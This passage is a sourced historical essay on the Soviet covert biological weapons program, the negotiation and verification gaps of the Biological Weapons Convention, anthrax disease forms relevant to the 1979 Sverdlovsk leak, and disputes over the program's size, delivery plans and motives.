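# The Soviet covert biological weapons program and the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax leak

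## What did the Biological Weapons Convention ban, and what is anthrax?

The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons program ever known from the early 1970s until the country's collapse in 1991, and the work continued in Russia into 1992. The program violated the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972, and it came into force in 1975. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city of Sverdlovsk, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and hid the real cause for more than a decade.

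*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) traces the program to 1928 and dates the decision to expand it massively to the very end of 1971. In those same weeks, the UN General Assembly approved the text of the Biological Weapons Convention, much of which came from a Soviet draft.

### Weapons and medicine

In 1970 the World Health Organization described biological agents as those that work by multiplying inside the victim and are intended for use in war to cause disease or death in people, animals or plants. Because the treaty does not define them, Goldblat (1997), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, treats this description as the authoritative definition. Toxins, the poisons that some living things produce, do not multiply, and governments disagreed over whether to count them as chemical or biological weapons.

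The word "intended" matters because a vaccine laboratory and a weapons plant may hold the same strain of bacteria. Samore (2021), who worked on the problem in the Clinton and Obama White Houses, points out in *Bioweapons research is banned by an international treaty* that factories for vaccines, antibiotics, vitamins and biological pesticides could also make weapons agents, and that a small staff in a small building might be enough. Nuclear and chemical programs usually need large plants and years of work, so inspectors have more to find.

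Defensive research further blurs the line between permitted and banned work. To test a vaccine, mask or detector, researchers need the pathogen and sometimes a device for delivering it. Specialists call such equipment and knowledge "dual use" because it has both peaceful and military uses. An offensive program, which aims to produce usable weapons, may differ from a defensive one mainly in its scale and in what its directors plan to do with the results.

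### How the treaty came about

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and germs in war. It left states free to make and keep both, and some states that joined reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Rissanen's *The Biological Weapons Convention* lists seven countries that worked on biological warfare during the Second World War, including the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States.

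The American program was still running in 1963, when Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist with a summer job at the US arms control agency, toured the army's laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland. In Statecraft's interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalled seeing a tall building with fake windows where the army made anthrax spores. When he asked why the army made them, his guide, a colonel, replied that they would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was the best reason to stop, because a country that could afford hydrogen bombs had nothing to gain by showing others a cheap substitute. He took the argument to Henry Kissinger, a friend from Harvard who became President Nixon's national security adviser in 1969.

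On 25 November 1969 Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) cited their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The United States would use no biological weapons, lethal or incapacitating, would dispose of its stocks, and would confine its research to defense. Meselson was recalling an argument he had won half a century earlier, and Nixon gave different reasons in public. But the two accounts are compatible, because a nuclear power loses little by giving up a weapon that is cheap for its rivals and unpredictable in its own hands.

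In the written statement of his decision, Public Papers of the Presidents' *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), Nixon assured Americans that it would not expose them to surprise, because the intelligence agencies would keep watching other countries' programs. The secret order behind the speech, the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), still permitted research into the offensive side of biological agents where planners needed it to work out a defense. The exception was reasonable, but a foreign observer looking at the laboratories from outside would have had trouble telling this research from an offensive program.

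The policy on toxin weapons was still unsettled. Meselson recalled that the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep them, while Kissinger favored a compromise that would have allowed toxins synthesized chemically and banned those made by organisms. Nixon renounced all toxin weapons in February 1970.

Britain had meanwhile proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, because its ministers thought agreement on chemical weapons was much further off. CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019) reproduces the British draft of 10 July 1969. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, an official history of the talks, Soviet diplomats argued against the proposal because the Geneva Protocol had treated the two kinds of weapon together and separating them might speed up the chemical arms race. American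 diplomats answered that many states held chemical weapons as a deterrent and would not give them up without reliable assurance that others would do the same.

The deadlock lasted until 30 March 1971, when the Soviet delegation in Geneva proposed its own draft, limited to biological weapons and toxins. The same day, Guhin told Kissinger in *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* that this was a substantial move toward the American position. Guhin thought Moscow was counting on the United States to ratify the Geneva Protocol, which it had never done. The Soviet leaders' other motives are harder to establish.

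American and Soviet negotiators then agreed on a common text between themselves and presented it on 5 August. Sims (2001), in *Four Decades of Missed Opportunities to Strengthen the BWC*, blames Nixon and Kissinger for the result, arguing that they wanted the treaty out of the way quickly so they could finish the nuclear arms talks. At first no other Western state would co-sponsor the American copy, but Britain, Canada, Italy and the Netherlands did so after seven weeks of revisions. The General Assembly endorsed the text on 16 December 1971 by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because it found the international controls too weak. Governments began signing on 10 April 1972, and the treaty took effect on 26 March 1975. By January 2026 it had 189 members, according to CBW Events.

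### What went missing in 1971

The British draft was stronger than the treaty in some respects, though not in all.

| | British draft, July 1969 | Soviet draft, March 1971 | Treaty, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of biological weapons | Banned expressly | No express ban | No express ban |
| Research aimed at producing them | Banned | No mention | No mention |
| Toxins | Outside the ban | Banned | Banned |
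| Complaint by a state under attack | To the UN Secretary-General | To the Security Council | To the Security Council |
| Complaint of secret production | To the Security Council | To the Security Council | To the Security Council |
| Routine on-site inspection | None | None | None |

As the bottom row shows, no article of the British draft provides for inspectors. The British government did not think verification possible and preferred an unverified ban to none. George Thomson, a British minister, told Parliament that inspection would have to be too intrusive for many states to accept, and even then could not rule out secret production (Hansard, *Geneva Disarmament Committee Draft Treaty*, 1969). A letter to Meselson from the British side, now in the Meselson Archive, makes the same point about the working paper that preceded the draft. These documents contradict a common account, found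 in both Leitenberg and Samore, that the British proposal included on-site inspection and that the negotiators later dropped it. Samore adds that they did so to bring Moscow in.

Washington agreed. In the spring of 1971, Kissinger told Nixon in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that neither draft provided for on-site verification. He wrote that effective inspection would be extraordinarily intrusive "to us as well as to the USSR", and that a complaints procedure was adequate because the weapons were of doubtful use. The Soviet Union did not have to negotiate to keep inspectors out, because nobody had proposed them.

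The negotiators dropped the British clauses that banned research, expressly banned use, and gave the UN Secretary-General a role. Keeping them might not have made much difference to the Soviet program. The research clause covered only work aimed at forbidden production, and nobody would have had the right to inspect. The Secretary-General could have acted without the Security Council only if a state believed it was under attack. A foreign government that suspected a secret weapons plant would still have had to go to the Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto. In 1971 Sweden's Alva Myrdal and other neutral delegates tried and failed to exempt the fact-finding stage of a complaint from the veto, a change that might have mattered more than the British clauses. Thirty years later, Sims wrote that no state had ever used the complaint procedure.

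### What the treaty forbids

Article I bans members from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological agents or toxins unless both the type and the quantity are justified by preventing disease, protecting people or another peaceful purpose. It also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. Article II gave members nine months to destroy what they had or convert it to peaceful use. Other articles forbid members from helping anyone else acquire the weapons and require them to consult one another when problems arise.

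The treaty's central test combines type, quantity and purpose. A small culture of anthrax bacteria in a vaccine institute passes it, but tons of the same organism stored beside bombs would not. The treaty offers little help with cases in between, and Goldblat's criticism is mostly about these. The parties never agreed how much of an agent a defensive laboratory may reasonably hold. They need not declare what they hold, which laboratories work on it, or even whether they ever had biological weapons. The United States announced that it had destroyed its stockpile. The Soviet Union falsely announced that it possessed nothing the treaty prohibited, and the treaty gave no other member the right to send inspectors. By contrast, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relied on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency to check nuclear materials.

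The lack of an explicit ban on use matters less, because a state would have to break the ban on possession before it could use a weapon. In 1996, the members also formally declared that use would violate the treaty.

### Anthrax

Anthrax is a disease of grazing animals, chiefly cattle, sheep and goats, caused by the bacterium *Bacillus anthracis*. Outside a living body the bacterium forms spores, dormant cells with a tough coat that can survive in soil for decades until an animal takes them in. People usually catch the disease from infected animals or from their meat, hides and wool.

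The type of illness depends on how the spores enter the body. Spores that enter through a cut cause skin anthrax, by far the most common form in nature. It produces a sore with a black scab, and antibiotics nearly always cure it. Eating meat from a diseased animal can cause intestinal anthrax, with severe abdominal pain, vomiting and often bloody diarrhea. Breathing in spores causes inhalation anthrax, which begins like influenza, attacks the lymph nodes in the middle of the chest, and often kills within days of the first serious symptoms. It is rare outside laboratories and weapons programs, and doctors once knew it mainly as a disease of workers who sorted wool.

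The form of anthrax is evidence of how people caught it. Contaminated meat should produce intestinal cases, along with some skin cases among those who butchered the animals. A cluster of inhalation cases requires a source of airborne spores. In the final stage, the bacteria spread through the blood and damage many organs, so pathologists have to look for where the infection began. This evidence was central to the dispute over Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed illegally traded meat, while the early reports that reached the West, as Sims recounts, suggested inhalation anthrax.

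Inhalation anthrax does not spread from person to person. A release, however deadly, infects only the people who inhale the spores, and where they were at the time can help locate the source. Smallpox, which Samore lists among the agents the Soviet program mass-produced, could have kept spreading from person to person after a release.

### Use, secret development and accident

Deliberate use, covert development and accidental release are dangers that can each occur without the others. Deliberate use is an attack. Covert development means building a prohibited or undeclared capability while denying that it exists. It need not hurt anyone directly, but it creates material that a government might one day use or that might escape. Accidental release is an unintended escape from a laboratory, plant or test site, and it can happen at an open vaccine institute as well as at a secret weapons plant.

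The treaty treats covert development, use and accidents very unevenly. It prohibits covert development outright but gives members almost no means of detecting it. It rules out use only by implication. Its one sentence on accidents, in Article II, requires safety precautions while a state destroys its old stocks, and nothing covers the safety of a working laboratory. Yet an attack would fall on an enemy, while an accident is most likely to kill people who live near the site, most of whom will know nothing about the work inside.

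A restrained but secretive state develops a weapon of mass destruction in secret but holds back from using it. The Soviet Union of the 1970s and 1980s comes close to this description, although the United States accused it of supplying and using toxins in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. Sims lists these among the accusations of the period that nobody proved or withdrew. Restraint here describes a state's conduct and reveals little about its intentions. Leitenberg describes at least seven or eight Soviet mobilization plants, factories kept ready to start making weapons agents if a major war with the United States seemed near. No such war came, so nobody knows how long the Soviet Union would have held back during one.

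## How was the Soviet program organized, and how large was it?

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) traces the program to a secret decree in 1928, which put the army's chemical warfare agency in charge of both biological weapons and defenses against them. In the 1930s the security police ran a laboratory in a former monastery and kept test animals in its chapel. In 1937 a researcher from the army's main institute unknowingly carried plague to Moscow, and the government moved the institute to an island in a lake. The German invasion later forced it to move to the city of Kirov. Stalin's police arrested many of the country's microbiologists and made some of them work as prisoners. After the war the army learned from captured staff of Japan's germ warfare unit and opened new institutes at Compound 19 in Sverdlovsk and at Zagorsk, near Moscow.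 By the late 1960s progress had stalled. Stalin and Khrushchev had both backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and few Soviet microbiologists understood the molecular biology that was transforming the field in the West. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked for Biopreparat, claimed that the military command considered closing the program.

### The expansion

According to Leitenberg, the Communist Party's Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved the expansion at the end of 1971. Zilinskas dates the decision only to between 1969 and 1971, because the documents that would settle the matter remain classified. He describes a top-secret government edict in 1971 that gave priority to modern biotechnology for military purposes and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, and a second edict in 1974 that promoted the same techniques in medicine, agriculture and industry.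 Biopreparat was established in April 1974, so the secret organization developed alongside the civilian industry to which it supposedly belonged.

The General Staff of the armed forces set up a small new office, the 15th Directorate, to run the enlarged program. Its chief until 1985 was General Yefim Smirnov, an army doctor and former Minister of Health who had headed its predecessor. According to a 2013 presentation at the University of Maryland, the directorate was responsible for the military side of research, production and testing, while the Military Industrial Commission, the government body that oversaw every Soviet weapon from the building of the factory onward, had a supervisory role. Four organizations carried out most of the program's work.

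| Organization | Main known sites | Part in the program |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defense | Kirov, Compound 19 in Sverdlovsk, Zagorsk, Vozrozhdeniye Island | Military research, production and field tests |
| Biopreparat | Koltsovo, Obolensk, Leningrad, Lyubuchany, Stepnogorsk | Research on new strains, and production capacity for wartime |
| Ministry of Health | Anti-plague institutes, including Volgograd | Mainly defense, with some help to the weapons laboratories |
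| Ministry of Agriculture | Pokrov and other veterinary institutes | Weapons against livestock and crops |

Of the army's three institutes, Kirov had long led research, Zagorsk specialized in viruses, and Compound 19 mass-produced agents for weapons. After the 1979 accident, the army closed the production plant at Compound 19 and transferred its work to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. Stepnogorsk belonged to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian enterprise.

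Vozrozhdeniye Island, in the Aral Sea, was the army's proving ground. Scientists first used it in the 1930s, abandoned it during the war and returned in the 1950s. From then on it was the only place in the Soviet Union where the army tested biological weapons in the open air. The island's remoteness hid the tests and was supposed to keep the public safe, although Zilinskas attributes a 1971 smallpox outbreak in the port of Aralsk to one of the tests.

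The Health Ministry's part is the hardest to classify. It ran the anti-plague system, a public health network that protected the country from plague and other dangerous infections. In the 1960s the network also took charge of Problem 5, the secret program for defense against biological attack. Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, judges the system's role in the offensive program minor but real. The system's researchers had orders to report any especially virulent strains they found in the field to Biopreparat and the Ministry of Defense. From 1983 to 1990 the institute at Volgograd supplied Biopreparat with the bacteria that cause glanders and melioidosis, two animal diseases that can also infect people, and Biopreparat's laboratory at Obolensk developed weapons strains from them. The Volgograd scientists could have believed throughout that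 they were working on defense.

Least is known about the Agriculture Ministry. Its program, code-named Ekology, aimed to develop weapons against animals and plants. Zilinskas's list of the agents the Soviet Union developed into weapons after 1972 includes foot-and-mouth disease and three other livestock diseases.

### Biopreparat as a cover

Much of Biopreparat's cover story was true. Its factories made medicines, and by 1988 it controlled the Soviet production of vaccines and antibiotics. Western pharmaceutical companies did business with it. *The Soviet Union's Invisible Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Rimmington's history of the organization, draws on interviews with British bioscience firms that had dealt with it. The Soviet government had been hiding weapons capacity inside working factories since before Biopreparat existed. In the late 1950s it began building microbiological plants at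 Berdsk, in Siberia, and at Omutninsk, near Kirov, that could switch from civilian products to weapons agents in a war. Biopreparat took over both plants in 1974.

Soviet officials prepared more than one cover story, or "legend", for the same building. They presented a Biopreparat institute to most of the world as part of the drug industry. If an outsider learned that its staff worked with a dangerous virus, officials would say they were developing a vaccine. A regional official who asked why the institute was so closely guarded would be told that its research was defensive and therefore secret. This last story was hard to challenge because Problem 5, the defensive program, was real, employed scientists and was legal under the Biological Weapons Convention. It concealed the offensive program against people, code-named Ferment.

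The arrangement worked only as long as the defensive program stayed secret too. If the Soviet Union had been open about its vaccines and detectors, "defensive and therefore secret" would no longer have been a plausible answer. It could have published its defensive research without breaking any treaty, and openness might have reassured other governments. Zilinskas notes that anti-plague scientists published some of their work, but that the Soviet literature never identified it as defense against biological weapons.

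Ferment's scientists at Biopreparat knew about Problem 5 because they needed it as an alibi. Problem 5's scientists, with the possible exception of some directors, did not know about Ferment. Access to the offensive program required a special permit, the F clearance, and Zilinskas judges that the program was more secret than the nuclear one, because nuclear weapons were legal. He found that most of the scientists, engineers and technicians who worked on Ferment and Ekology did not know the work's ultimate purpose. This largely explains how so large a program stayed hidden, since most of its employees could not have revealed what it was for. The people inside the weapons laboratories did know its purpose. All those whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed had attended KGB briefings on the biological weapons that the United States was supposedly still developing.

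Biopreparat was officially a civilian organization that made medicines, but generals ran it and it reported to the 15th Directorate. Slides from a 2011 talk at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reproduce notes that Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, took in July 1989, when the head of Biopreparat, Yuri Kalinin, addressed a Politburo commission. Kalinin called biological weapons the poor man's atom bomb and gave their relative cost as 1 dollar, against 800 for nuclear weapons and 2,000 for conventional ones. Meselson had heard much the same argument at Fort Detrick.

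### How large was it?

Published figures for the size of the program seem to conflict, mainly because they count different things.

Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities across all four organizations, plus the test site on the island. Zilinskas lists only nine major offensive facilities for the 1980s, four run by the military and five by Biopreparat, but this list leaves out the many institutes and factories with a supporting or standby role. Some accounts say Biopreparat alone had at least 40 facilities in 15 cities by 1988. That number includes ordinary drug and vaccine plants, so it does not corroborate Leitenberg's similar total.

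Leitenberg estimates that the mobilization plants, which numbered at least seven or eight, could together have started making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order from Moscow. Only Stepnogorsk has a reliable capacity figure, about 300 metric tons of anthrax spores in a ten-month production cycle. Eight plants of that size would have made about 2,400 tons, so the estimate is plausible, though the plants may have differed. These tonnages are what the plants could have produced in a crisis, not what the army had in store. Popular accounts that treat them as stockpiles make the standing arsenal look far larger than the evidence warrants.

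Leitenberg counts 13 weapons agents that the Soviet Union had proven in tests by 1990, along with the means of delivering them. Zilinskas's list of agents made into weapons after 1972 has 15 entries, including anthrax, plague, smallpox and the Marburg virus. The two men wrote the standard history of the program together, so their counts probably differ because "proven" is a stricter criterion, not because they disagree about the facts.

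The staff figures vary most. Theriot, reviewing the history *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, cites its total of 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff for the whole program. An essay in The New York Review of Books gives 60,000 by the time the Soviet Union collapsed. The usual estimate for Biopreparat alone is 30,000 to 40,000. If all these figures were counted in similar ways, the army and the other ministries employed some 25,000 to 35,000 more. That assumption is doubtful, because Biopreparat's payroll included people who packed antibiotics and had nothing to do with weapons. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, told American intelligence agencies that at least 30,000 scientists had worked on biological weapons. His number fits the others better if it refers to all Biopreparat employees. The total of 65,000 is therefore best read as the size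 of the apparatus that supported the program. Far fewer people knowingly built weapons, and no source gives a reliable figure for them.

### What Ferment aimed at

Before 1972, Soviet scientists, like those in other countries, looked for useful strains in nature and improved them through breeding and selection. Leitenberg and Zilinskas write in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) that the purpose of the Ferment program was to use genetic engineering to create strains that had never existed in nature. The planners wanted agents that would resist antibiotics, evade vaccines and be hard for doctors to identify.

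Leitenberg observes that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972, including the search for antibiotic resistance, had a visible precedent in the American program that Nixon had closed. The Soviet program differed in its tools and its persistence. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the 2012 book by the Federation of American Scientists, describes years of effort to combine genetic material from different organisms, which no other national program had tried.

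Laboratory results were slow to reach the arsenal. According to Leitenberg, the stockpiles in 1990 still consisted of classical strains of bacteria and viruses without genetic modification. After nearly two decades and billions of rubles, the army's usable weapons were therefore much like those of an earlier generation. Carus (2014), in a review of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, suggests this was partly because living organisms often gain or lose traits unexpectedly, while weapons designers need predictability above all. Soviet science had also started from far behind. The research was still dangerous, since scientists had created modified strains and a laboratory accident could happen even if the army had not stockpiled them.

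### How good is the evidence?

The history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas is the fullest account. They interviewed about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists and dozens of other people, and they used Central Committee papers and declassified British and American documents. But their witnesses came overwhelmingly from Biopreparat. In 2006 Zilinskas wrote that nobody from the Ministry of Defense had yet spoken truthfully about the military program, and that anyone who reveals its details risks prison under Russian law. Outsiders therefore know least about the ministry, which built the weapons and would have used them, and most about Biopreparat, which did the research.

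The book's bias shows in its omissions. Carus points out that it has nothing on the laboratories that served the intelligence agencies or on the Agriculture Ministry's program. It describes only two weapons, an aircraft sprayer and an explosive bomblet apparently based on an American design. Carus finds it hard to believe that such a vast program produced so few. He may be right, but the number could also be accurate. A program with generous research budgets and few clear military tasks might well have produced far more research than weapons.

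Rimmington's history adds documents on Biopreparat from Russian state archives. These can establish when an organization was created or which factories it took over, so they are a useful check on memory and on what defectors may have wanted their new hosts to believe. Their weakness is that they record Biopreparat's official business, which was partly a cover.

The best-known insider account is Alibek's memoir, *Biohazard* (1999). Alibek ran one of the program's largest production plants before he rose to the leadership of Biopreparat, and his book includes a map of Soviet installations that marks the mobilization plants with their own symbol. He is less reliable on matters further from his own experience. *Selling the threat of bioterrorism* (Los Angeles Times, 2007) quotes Philip Russell, a retired American general and physician who worked on the government's smallpox defenses. Russell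 said Alibek had solid firsthand information about anthrax production, but came to find him "more fanciful than precise" on subjects such as genetically engineered smallpox. When pressed on a claim that Soviet scientists had put Ebola genes into the smallpox virus, Alibek turned out to have no direct knowledge of it. He told the newspaper that he had relied on articles in Russian scientific journals.

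Some of Alibek's other claims have held up less well. As a student, he concluded that the Red Army had infected German troops with tularemia, or rabbit fever, near Stalingrad in 1942. Historians later replied that the disease was native to the region and was already spreading among civilians before the Germans arrived. In 2003 he said he had no doubt that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. By then he also had a financial interest in American fears of biological attack. By his own count, he won about $28 million in federal grants and contracts for himself and his employers.

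Alibek's financial interest is a reason for caution about his later warnings, but it does little to undermine his account of the Soviet program's basic structure. He gave that account to intelligence officers in 1992, years before he had anything to sell. It agreed with what Vladimir Pasechnik, the former director of Biopreparat's Leningrad institute, told the British after defecting in 1989. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) includes translations of Central Committee papers in which senior officials discuss how to conceal the program. It is sensible to trust Alibek on the plants and projects he managed, and to look for a second source on anything he learned from others.

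### Were there germ warheads for intercontinental missiles?

The program's plans for missiles are disputed. In February 1998, Alibek told the American press that Soviet plans called for loading hundreds of tons of anthrax and smaller quantities of smallpox and plague on the warheads of intercontinental missiles, according to a Jamestown Foundation summary of a New York Times report. Later accounts named the giant SS-18 missile and estimated that one of them could kill half the population of a city the size of New York.

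Leitenberg told Congress in 2014 that no evidence of such a warhead had been found. The only delivery systems he could confirm were sprayers for medium bombers and bomblets dropped from aircraft. Neither could reach any part of the United States except Alaska, so he concluded that the targets must have been Europe, NATO's forces there, and China. In a passage of their book that the Federation of American Scientists quotes, he and Zilinskas state more bluntly that no SS-18 system for delivering bomblets "was ever completed, none was ever tested".

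The statement that no evidence of a biological warhead was found is easier to defend than the statement that none existed. If there was a warhead, missile designers and Ministry of Defense officers would have known about it, but none of them has talked. Zilinskas writes that Biopreparat's scientists lacked the clearance to know how the army meant to use their work, and that they picked up what they knew from military colleagues on the job or in relaxed moments. This undermines Alibek's claim that there was a warhead, which may have started as such talk. It also weakens Leitenberg and Zilinskas's denial, since they relied heavily on the same kind of witnesses.

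Other testimony came from people closer to the missile forces. Between 1990 and 1993, American researchers interviewed senior Soviet planners and analysts about strategy. By Zilinskas's estimate, about 90 percent of the material they collected concerned nuclear weapons and their delivery. The words "biology" and "biological" appear nowhere in the two published volumes. This is weak evidence against the deployment of biological warheads in silos alongside nuclear ones, since someone in the group might have been expected to mention them. Zilinskas concludes only that secrecy was so strict that few people, even on the General Staff, knew the biological program existed.

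The best argument on the other side is the choice of agents. Zilinskas reconstructs a possible plan for the aftermath of a nuclear war, in which smallpox or plague would spread among the surviving Americans and keep the United States from recovering first. Anthrax would have suited this plan less well because it is not contagious. But the plan required a way to carry the agents across an ocean. Either the Soviet Union had one or intended to build one, or it developed the agents for use against nearer enemies, or the scientists went ahead without waiting for the generals to decide. Many of the scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought the target was China, which aircraft could reach. Zilinskas doubts that the army would have used smallpox there, because it could have spread to neighboring countries.

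Hoffman's research did not settle how the Soviet Union planned to deliver its biological weapons. He worked through thousands of pages of Katayev's papers, which cover Soviet arms decisions in the 1980s, but the 2011 slides at Livermore, which draw on the same papers, still list the means of delivery among the unknowns: "planes, cruise missiles, or ICBMs?" Carus reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas date the start of work on a cruise missile for biological agents to the last years of the Cold War. That date fits poorly with the idea that a working intercontinental warhead already existed, although an army may want both.

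Alibek's statement and the firmest denial conflict less than they seem to. As the Jamestown Foundation relayed it, his statement was about what the program called for, while the denial concerns what engineers completed and tested. Most likely, Soviet planners wanted a germ warhead and may have begun designing one, but never had one they could fire. Only the closed archives of the Ministry of Defense could confirm this. If so, the Soviet Union could have attacked Western Europe or China with the biological weapons it had in 1990, but it had no proven way to deliver them to American cities.

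## Why did Soviet leaders break a treaty they had just signed?

Soviet leaders signed the Biological Weapons Convention in bad faith in April 1972. They had approved the enlarged weapons program some months earlier, so the government was working on the ban and the weapons at the same time.

Historians have offered four main explanations. Soviet officials may have assumed that the Americans were cheating, or an American deception operation may have convinced them of it. Soviet biologists wanted money, and the army may have wanted the weapons for a major war. Several of these could be true at once, because different people made different parts of the decision.

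Brezhnev probably did not choose the weapons. Zilinskas cites General Andrian Danilevich, a senior strategist on the General Staff, who said that Brezhnev avoided military questions and trembled when an exercise required him to decide on using nuclear weapons. Brezhnev let the Minister of Defense determine what forces the country needed. His approval still mattered, because once officials heard that he favored a policy, they understood that "there is an opinion" and carried it out without asking questions. Zilinskas infers that Brezhnev endorsed modern biotechnology in general and left its military uses to the General Staff.

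### Did Moscow think the Americans were cheating?

Before 1969, Soviet fears of an American program were justified. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) describes a top-secret Soviet decree of August 1967 that reviewed the evidence of a large American chemical and biological weapons effort and called for preparations to match it. Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst, could not obtain the text but found the decree listed in an index to the Central Committee's closed files.

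After Nixon ended the American program, Soviet officials began claiming that the army's laboratories had closed but the work had moved to universities and private companies. This was false, but it had some basis. Zilinskas cites a US Army report to Congress showing that before 1969 the program had placed 288 contracts with educational institutions and 440 with industrial firms.

Soviet officers also read American publications as if they were Soviet ones. In November 1970, the journal of a US Army staff college led with an article on weapons that might harm some ethnic groups and spare others. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have had official approval. Zilinskas assumes that the article reached General Smirnov, the head of the biological program. In *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, his notes on a talk by Leitenberg, Wellerstein (2012) writes that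 Soviet officials were convinced the Americans were violating the treaty because they would have done so themselves.

In August 1972 Boris Petrovsky, the Soviet Minister of Health, led a team of four to Fort Detrick, where cancer researchers were taking over the US Army's laboratories. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial, and a tour of a few buildings indeed could not rule out secret work elsewhere. But the Central Committee had approved the expansion about eight months earlier, so the visit could not have influenced the original decision.

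There are good reasons to doubt that Soviet leaders sincerely feared a secret American biological weapons program. Leitenberg told Congress that Soviet intelligence never identified a site where the United States could have been doing such work between 1971 and 1992. Zilinskas argues that the heads of the KGB and the GRU (military intelligence) must have known that the American program had closed. He infers this from their access to raw reports, and no witness has confirmed it. But the GRU did have a record of exaggerating American strength to the General Staff, which used the figures to win funding.

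Moscow never proposed inspections, although leaders who feared a hidden American arsenal would have had a reason to ask for them. This is only limited evidence that they did not fear one, because inspections could also have exposed the Soviet Union's own program. Many of the scientists and officers who sat through the KGB's briefings probably did doubt that the United States had given up its biological weapons. For senior leaders, that doubt may have been mainly a useful argument that nobody could refute.

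### The American deception

The United States supplied some of the false evidence. From about 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence misleading information about American chemical and biological research, partly through Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU officer secretly working for the Americans. At first they wanted to mislead Soviet scientists about which agents the United States was studying. Wellerstein describes how, after the Soviets observed a test near Johnston Island in the Pacific, the Americans used a double agent to convince them that it had involved a different organism.

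The operation became more dangerous after November 1969. Its managers told Moscow that the United States had kept a secret offensive program despite Nixon's announcement. The rest of the U.S. government, which was then negotiating with the Soviet Union on nuclear and biological weapons, did not know they were doing this. According to Leitenberg's University of Maryland slides, the FBI eventually briefed a State Department group, and someone there alerted the National Security Council. The operation ended in mid-1971.

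Leitenberg does not know whether the Americans sent any closing message. Wellerstein points out that it is hard to see what they could have said. If they had admitted that the earlier reports were false, Soviet intelligence would have had no reason to believe the correction.

In their 2012 book, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the deception operation "a horrendous mistake". They wrote that it "may have led to the massive expansion" of the anthrax program. The Bangor Daily News reported their view that Soviet officials appeared to have increased anthrax production because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same. In 2014, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. He based this on interviews with former Politburo staff, Foreign Ministry officials and senior managers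 of the weapons program.

The two statements are compatible because they concern different decisions. A government that had already decided to keep biological weapons still had to choose which ones to make and how much of each. A report that the Americans were secretly making anthrax could have influenced that choice without being the reason for the program.

Neither statement rests on much evidence. The Central Committee papers that Leitenberg consulted never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992, at least fifteen years after it ended. None of his informants had heard of it, but most were scientists, and the GRU is unlikely to have shown them a prized spy's reports. Leitenberg's conclusion about the treaty is still the more convincing of the two. The Soviet program was about forty years old when the Americans began pretending to have a secret one, and there is better evidence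 of pressure from inside the Soviet Union.

### The scientists' campaign

Much of that pressure came from Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with many contacts in the West. He had joined the Communist Party at 28 and become a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties. By the early 1970s he was one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo and also advised the Military Industrial Commission. He saw that Western biologists were pulling far ahead, and he had access to the people who could pay for Soviet biologists to catch up.

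According to Pasechnik, Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 that the country needed the new biotechnology for weapons and would have to support it on the scale of the early nuclear program. Pasechnik never read the memorandum but heard about it from friends at the Academy. The University of Maryland slides list Baev, Scriabin and Zhdanov as the memorandum's co-authors. Leitenberg calls their motive parochial because they were competing for money for molecular genetics research. Carus also describes biologists using the army's interest to get funds.

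Ovchinnikov supposedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas acknowledges that the remark may be apocryphal. In a version the Wall Street Journal printed in 1984, the drugs are vaccines and the weapon is a virus, which suggests the story changed as people retold it.

Better evidence that Ovchinnikov successfully lobbied the top Soviet leadership comes from two men who had no wish to expose a weapons program. Ovchinnikov himself told the American geneticist Joshua Lederberg in June 1985 that he had won Brezhnev's personal backing to modernize Soviet biology through molecular genetics, though he spoke only of medicine and agriculture. In 2013 Vadim Ivanov, the director of Ovchinnikov's old institute, praised him for persuading the party leadership to fund "biosecurity" through decrees in 1973, 1981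 and 1985, and described the purpose as defense against threats.

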